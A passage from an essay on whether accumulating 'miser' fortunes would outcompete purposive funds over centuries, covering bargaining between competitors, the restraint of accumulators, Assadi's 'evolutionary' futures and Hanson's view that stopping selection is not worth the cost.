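When competition is wasteful, the competitors can often do better by agreeing to stop. If neither civilisation in the race burned its stars, each would have ten times as much to use, whether both wanted happy people or one wanted happy people and the other paperclips. They would still have to trust each other, but both would want the agreement to work.

Carlsmith points out that a locust has no reason to make this agreement. It doesn't mind burning resources, so an offer to avoid the burning is worth nothing to it. A miser is easier to deal with because he wants to have the wealth and hates to see it burned. Others may also be able to trade with him over timing. A founder who needs money this century could borrow from a miser who doesn't mind waiting, and repay him with interest.

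If holders can't bargain with a competitor, they have reason to restrain it or to prevent anyone from creating it. They would have time to act, because misers with an advantage of one percentage point need almost five centuries to go from 1% of wealth to half, and governments have restricted private fortunes much faster than that.

It is hard to identify the right targets. Before its spending date, Wendt's fund looks just like a miser's, and a miser's trustees can write an inspiring purpose into their deed. A law that forced every fund to spend its capital within 200 years would stop the accumulators, but it would also force Wendt's trustees to spend everything before the science was ready. Milder rules, such as the American requirement to pay out about 5% a year, have the same defect on a smaller scale. And a government powerful enough to judge which purposes are genuine could easily abuse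 that power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable restraint on locust-like competitors, but he also worries about tyranny and stagnation.

### Ending the competition

Selection on wealth could also stop. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over it. Nearly everyone ended up farming, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they replaced.

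Assadi describes three ways to avoid such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Independent powers could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If each had an even chance of happening after the ones before it had failed, the chance that none happened would be one in eight. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers, but argues that anyone who dismisses such a future must be very confident that at least one of the three will occur.

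Easy defence would help founders most directly. A fund that could protect its cathedral cheaply could stop competing for wealth and keep what it had built, however rich the lineages that only accumulate became.

The present variety of purposes isn't much evidence about the long run. Assadi notes that technology now changes so quickly that a different set of practices becomes advantageous before selection for the previous set is complete. If progress slows, there may be enough time for selection to finish. On the other hand, Forethought observes that patient values may never win if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last. The same would be true of accumulators.

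Timing also matters because competition can change what the competitors want. An order that ended competition late might preserve the goals of whoever had won by then. In an exchange with Hanson in 2000, Hal Finney asked whether the first colonisers of space could prevent the race to burn resources by locking certain principles into their daughter colonies. They would have to do this before the launch.

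Hanson agrees that stopping evolution would prevent the outcome he predicts, and he sees no other way to prevent it, but he doesn't think it is worth attempting. He thinks it would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met another. Worse, he fears that a civilisation which clung to its old values in a changing universe would slowly rot.

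This is a serious objection to permanent stasis, but competition might not have to stop everywhere and forever. An order could let firms compete to sell bread and engines and still break up the largest idle fortunes every few centuries. If the order collapsed for a hundred years, a miser whose wealth grew one percentage point faster each year would become only 2.6 times richer relative to the others, and a restored order could undo that. But if the order had a 0.1% chance each year of collapsing permanently, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand.

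### Two kinds of disagreement

Much of this dispute is about facts. An economist could estimate guarding costs by comparing endowments that pay for outside inspection with similar ones that don't. Engineers may learn whether burning a star system would make a ship any faster. Whether competition will last is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer because it depends on governments and weapons that don't exist yet.

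Which of the five funds won depends on the standard used to judge them. An accountant would say the miser won, while the founder who wanted hospitals would say she did. Hanson's standard is how closely future behaviour resembles one's own, and by that standard the founder lost when her trustees closed the fund. Land welcomes the outcome he predicts because he thinks nothing deserves more trust than intelligence. But someone could accept all his predictions and still wish the resources had gone to the hospitals.

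The choice of standard affects what a founder should do. If she wants the distant future to contain people like her, she should take Hanson's advice in *Long Views Are Competitive* and think harder than other people about rivals, since a small disadvantage that a firm can survive for a year may ruin it over several decades. If she wants a particular result, she might prefer the suggestion of one of his readers, who argues that people should plan for worlds in which competition is weak, because a highly competitive world may end up in much the same state whatever anyone does now. That reasoning fails if she can achieve her result before the competition has run its course, as she might with a cure. In that case she can plan for both kinds of world, and mainly needs to spend the money in time.
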